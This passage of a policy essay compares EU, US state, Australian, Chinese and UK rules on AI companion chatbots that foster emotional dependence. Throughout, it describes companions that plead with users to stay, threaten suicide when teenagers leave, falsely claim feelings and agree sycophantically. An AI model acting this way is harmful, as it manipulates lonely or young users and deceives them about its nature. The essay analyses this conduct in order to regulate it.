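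Domínguez de Olazábal also fears that companies will use the off switch as a defence. The draft does not make clear whether a chatbot that pleads with users could be unlawful under Article 10 even if they can turn the pleading off. Legislators could easily fix this by stating that compliance with Article 17 does not excuse manipulation under Article 10.

The Act would let the Commission investigate the most widespread infringements itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, the same maximum as under the DSA. National consumer authorities would handle other infringements.

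### The AI Act on manipulation

The EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation has applied since February 2025 and covers AI systems of any size. NYSBA's *The Impact of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act also applies to providers outside the EU if people use their system or its output in the EU. The Act can therefore apply to a small companion app from California. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

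To establish a breach of Article 5(1)(a), a regulator has to show that a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also has to show that these techniques materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only if they distort behaviour and significant harm is likely.

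Some of this fits emotional dependence. Under the preamble, harm can be psychological and can build up over time, and the provider need not have intended it. When Lena's chatbot told her that the evenings were its favourite part of the day, it was deceptive in an obvious sense, because the software has no favourite part of the day.

The rest of the test would be difficult to meet. A regulator would have to connect the sentence to a decision Lena would not otherwise have made, and that decision to significant harm. If the chatbot agreed with her because raters had preferred agreement during training, the provider could deny that the technique was purposeful. Loneliness is also not among the vulnerabilities listed in Article 5(1)(b). *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls the Act's safeguards "feeble". That seems fair for slow,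 unintended dependence, but less so for a companion that threatens suicide when a teenager tries to leave.

The AI Act also imposes duties on "systemic risk", different from the DSA's. They apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs to this group. Developers must evaluate these models and reduce serious risks from their capabilities. The code of practice that most leading developers signed in 2025 lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks to assess, but describes it mainly as persuasion or deception aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. A model that makes a small share of users dependent without persuading them of anything is at best a marginal case.

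Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that a provider whose model is part of a service designated under the DSA meets the corresponding model duties through its DSA risk management, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. This makes the DSA assessment more important for ChatGPT. A company that builds a companion app on someone else's model usually has no model-level duties, even though it writes the persona and decides when the character sends messages.

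### US state laws

California and New York have the best-known US laws on companion chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law sets no minimum number of users, so it can apply to both a small companion app and ChatGPT. It exempts customer-service bots and some game characters.

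CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, highlights the requirements that operators remind users they are talking to an artificial system and stop the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. Operators must give the reminder where a reasonable person might otherwise think the chatbot was human. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexually explicit content. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

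An early version of SB 243 would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent unpredictable rewards that encourage more use of the chatbot. Legislators removed this requirement, the one that dealt most directly with engagement optimisation, before passing the bill. The final law addresses suicide and disclosure much more than emotional dependence.

New York's law has applied since 5 November 2025. It defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation (though this notice need not appear more than once a day) and at least every three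 hours while it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Unlike most rules in this field, New York's reminders apply to adults. Lena would read one each evening, but her hour with the chatbot would be too short to trigger the three-hour reminder. The evidence that such reminders reduce attachment is also poor. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), the policy institute ITIF supports teaching children that AI systems have no emotions, but considers warning labels and disclosures mostly ineffective.

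On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have barred companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm. He feared that its broad restrictions could amount to a ban on minors using chatbots. The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, responded with its *Model Legislation*, which would explicitly ban companion chatbots for children and require companies to check users' ages.

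Many states took up chatbot bills in 2026. Washington State's HB 2225, as introduced that January, covered disclosure and also "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, such as prompting them to return for emotional support. These techniques are similar to the companionship nudging that Public Citizen describes, and they raise a concern similar to the one behind Article 14 of the EU's KIDS Act. The bill would address causes of dependence that an on-screen notice does not.

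The states have not agreed on which chatbots such laws should cover. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services concluded that the distinction between companion chatbots and other chatbots that people use for companionship is not meaningful for policy, because the risks come from the underlying model and the design. But a definition can also be too broad. *Leveling Up Regulation*, by Frei, Kartheuser and Sparzynski, gives the example of the CHAT Act, a federal bill whose definition of a companion could include fairly harmless video game characters. New York's law avoids some of this by covering only chatbots with all three relationship features, but a provider could try to escape it by removing just one, such as the unprompted questions.

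Congress may replace parts of this patchwork. A Senate bill, the GUARD Act, would bar under-18s from companion chatbots and require age verification. It won a 22–0 vote, but Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reported in May that senators expected it to face significant hurdles on the Senate floor. Technology and civil liberties groups object that it could restrict protected speech and create privacy risks. A separate House package, also called the KIDS Act, would set a single national standard. In a March summary, the Office of Rep. Guthrie (2026) argues that content-based restrictions violate the First Amendment and fail in court. Design rules, such as limits on notifications, may be easier to defend than rules on what a chatbot can write, though the two overlap in chatbots.

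### Australia, China and the United Kingdom

Olunrewaju notes in *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* that people seek companionship from general-purpose chatbots and chatbots inside social apps, as well as from dedicated companions. Australia, China and the UK differ in which chatbots their rules cover.

In Australia, industry codes registered by the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, have applied to AI companions since 9 March 2026. Providers have to stop children from having sexual conversations with chatbots or receiving material that encourages self-harm, suicide or disordered eating, and have to check users' ages if necessary. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million. The codes regulate types of content, so a chatbot could comply with them while telling a 15-year-old every night that nobody else understands her.

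China has come closest to regulating dependence itself. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. Under the draft, providers may not design these services to replace social contact or induce dependence. They must assess how dependent users are and intervene when someone shows signs of addiction. They must also remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and let them leave an emotional companion easily and without obstruction.

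The draft applies to adults as well as minors. It would require a security assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The DSA's threshold of 45 million monthly users is 450 times the second figure, even though the EU has a much smaller population than China. A companion app far too small for the Commission to designate could therefore need a security assessment in China.

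The drawback is that a provider has to monitor people's emotional lives continuously to measure each user's dependence, and in China the authorities have extensive access to the data companies hold. The ban on obstructing users who try to leave doesn't require this monitoring, because an inspector can test compliance by posing as a user. Other countries could adopt that part of the draft on its own.

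The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 has a gap much like the DSA's. It covers services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography. Ofcom, the regulator, told companies in 2024 that a chatbot falls under the Act if, for example, it searches several websites or lets users share the characters they create. A private companion chatbot that does neither is mostly outside the Act.

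The government has announced limits for under-18s on chatbots that simulate sexual relationships. According to Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality*, it also plans to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" on other chatbots, including general-purpose systems. CMS reports that a later progress statement focuses on features specifically designed for sexually explicit interaction. Teenagers could keep using mainstream chatbots, but providers would have to verify that users were over 18 before enabling those features. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall has indicated that wider measures will follow.

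Critics cited by CMS argue that a ban on chatbots whose main purpose is sexual or romantic could miss general companion apps that foster dependence. They are right that sexual content is a poor indicator of that risk. Lena's chatbot wrote nothing sexual or romantic, and a 15-year-old could have had the same conversations.

### Existing laws used against companions

Regulators can sometimes act against companion chatbots under existing data protection law. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. In April 2025, it fined Luka €5 million for processing data without a valid legal basis, informing users poorly and having no functioning age checks.

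The authority issued its first order within days of suspecting a risk to children, far faster than any DSA case. It did not have to show that Replika made anyone dependent, and it could act even though Luka was small. But the fine was for data protection failures, and a company could fix them all and still sell an equally clingy companion to adults. Data protection law gives regulators the most influence over memory and personalised messages, which depend on personal data, and much less over a model that agrees with everyone.

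The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The agency used its power to conduct studies, so it was not accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies' answers could still provide evidence that outside researchers have been unable to get. Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children* also mentions a letter in which 44 state attorneys general warned technology companies that they would be held accountable for their decisions on child safety.

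### Specific rules or a general duty

One argument for specific rules is that they make companies' obligations clearer. TikTok can argue that nobody could have derived a ban on infinite scroll from a duty to assess systemic risks, but a company told not to obstruct users who say goodbye could hardly make a similar argument. Specific rules can also apply to small companion apps, and they are quicker to enforce because a regulator doesn't need to examine the company's whole approach to risk.

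Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues that regulation should set a minimum standard for every competitor, as it does for medicines, because a company that makes its companion less addictive may lose users to one that doesn't. The DSA cannot do this while it binds ChatGPT but not the companion apps its users could move to.

The laws passed so far also have weaknesses. Legislators tend to require what is easy to draft and check, such as a notice every three hours, even when it is unlikely to help. Specific rules can also preserve an early guess about what causes dependence, as the KIDS Act's limit on memory might. Most of the laws protect only minors, partly because adults have a much stronger claim to choose a companion for themselves.

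A general duty to assess and reduce risk can adapt to new evidence. If next year's research showed that a chatbot's voice contributed more to emotional dependence than its memory, OpenAI would have to change its assessment without waiting for Parliament. The duty covers adults, and it extends to the training objective, advertising and retention targets, which a list of banned replies would not cover. Its weakness is that the provider writes the first risk assessment, and a regulator may need years to prove that the assessment was careless.

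In a May 2026 presentation, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2026) recommended adding "online chatbots" to the DSA as a third category, beside platforms and search engines, when the EU reviews the law in 2027. This would end the argument over whether a private conversation is part of a search engine. It would cover small companion apps only if legislators also lowered the user threshold, and the annual independent audit could then cost a small company more than it earns.

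Whether lawmakers restrict a practice or require providers to assess it should depend on how often it is harmful. Pleas to stay, threats when users leave and false claims of feelings do little good outside fiction that the user has asked for, so lawmakers can restrict them by default in every app without waiting for more research. Agreement, warmth and memory help some people and harm others, so a fixed limit would be a guess. It makes more sense to require large providers to measure the effects of these features and justify how they use them.

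The two approaches can also support each other. A specific ban gives auditors a definite benchmark, which they have lacked under Articles 34 and 35, and risk assessments could reveal which practices should be banned next. The Digital Fairness Act is the EU proposal best suited to this, because the Commission could add a manipulative practice to the blacklist after finding it in a DSA case. The table compares the main laws and proposals, with the DSA for reference.

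| Law | Status | Who it covers | What triggers the duty | What it requires on dependence | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | In force; ChatGPT from January 2027 | Designated platforms and search engines | 45 million monthly EU users and designation | Assess and reduce serious risks to well-being, at any age | European Commission |
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposal, September 2026 | AI companions and general conversational chatbots | Minors can use the chatbot; users count as minors until shown to be over 18 | Avoid simulated relationships likely to create dependence; limit memory | AI Act authorities |
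| Digital Fairness Act, Articles 10 and 17 | Proposal, November 2026 | Any trader with an online interface | A manipulative interface or addictive feature | No manipulation; mainly an off switch for addictive features | National consumer authorities and the Commission |
| AI Act, Article 5 | In force | AI systems of any size | Manipulation or exploitation with significant harm likely | Stop the practice | Mainly national authorities |
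| AI Act, model duties | In force | Developers of the most capable models | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Assess harmful manipulation; dependence is marginal | AI Office |
| California SB 243 | In force | Companion chatbots, broadly defined | Ability to sustain a relationship; extra duties for known minors | Disclosure; break reminders for minors | Injured users, through the courts |
| New York companion law | In force | AI companions with three relationship features | Operating such a companion | Regular reminders that it is not human, at any age | State attorney general |
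| Australian codes | In force | AI companions and other online services | Risk that children reach harmful content | Nothing directly; they restrict content | eSafety Commissioner |
| China's measures on human-like AI | Draft published December 2025 | Emotionally interactive AI | Offering the service; security assessment from 100,000 monthly users | Detect dependence, intervene, and let users leave | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities |
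| UK Online Safety Act | In force; further chatbot limits announced | User-to-user, search and pornography services | The chatbot's functions | Nothing specific; planned limits focus on sexual features for minors | Ofcom |
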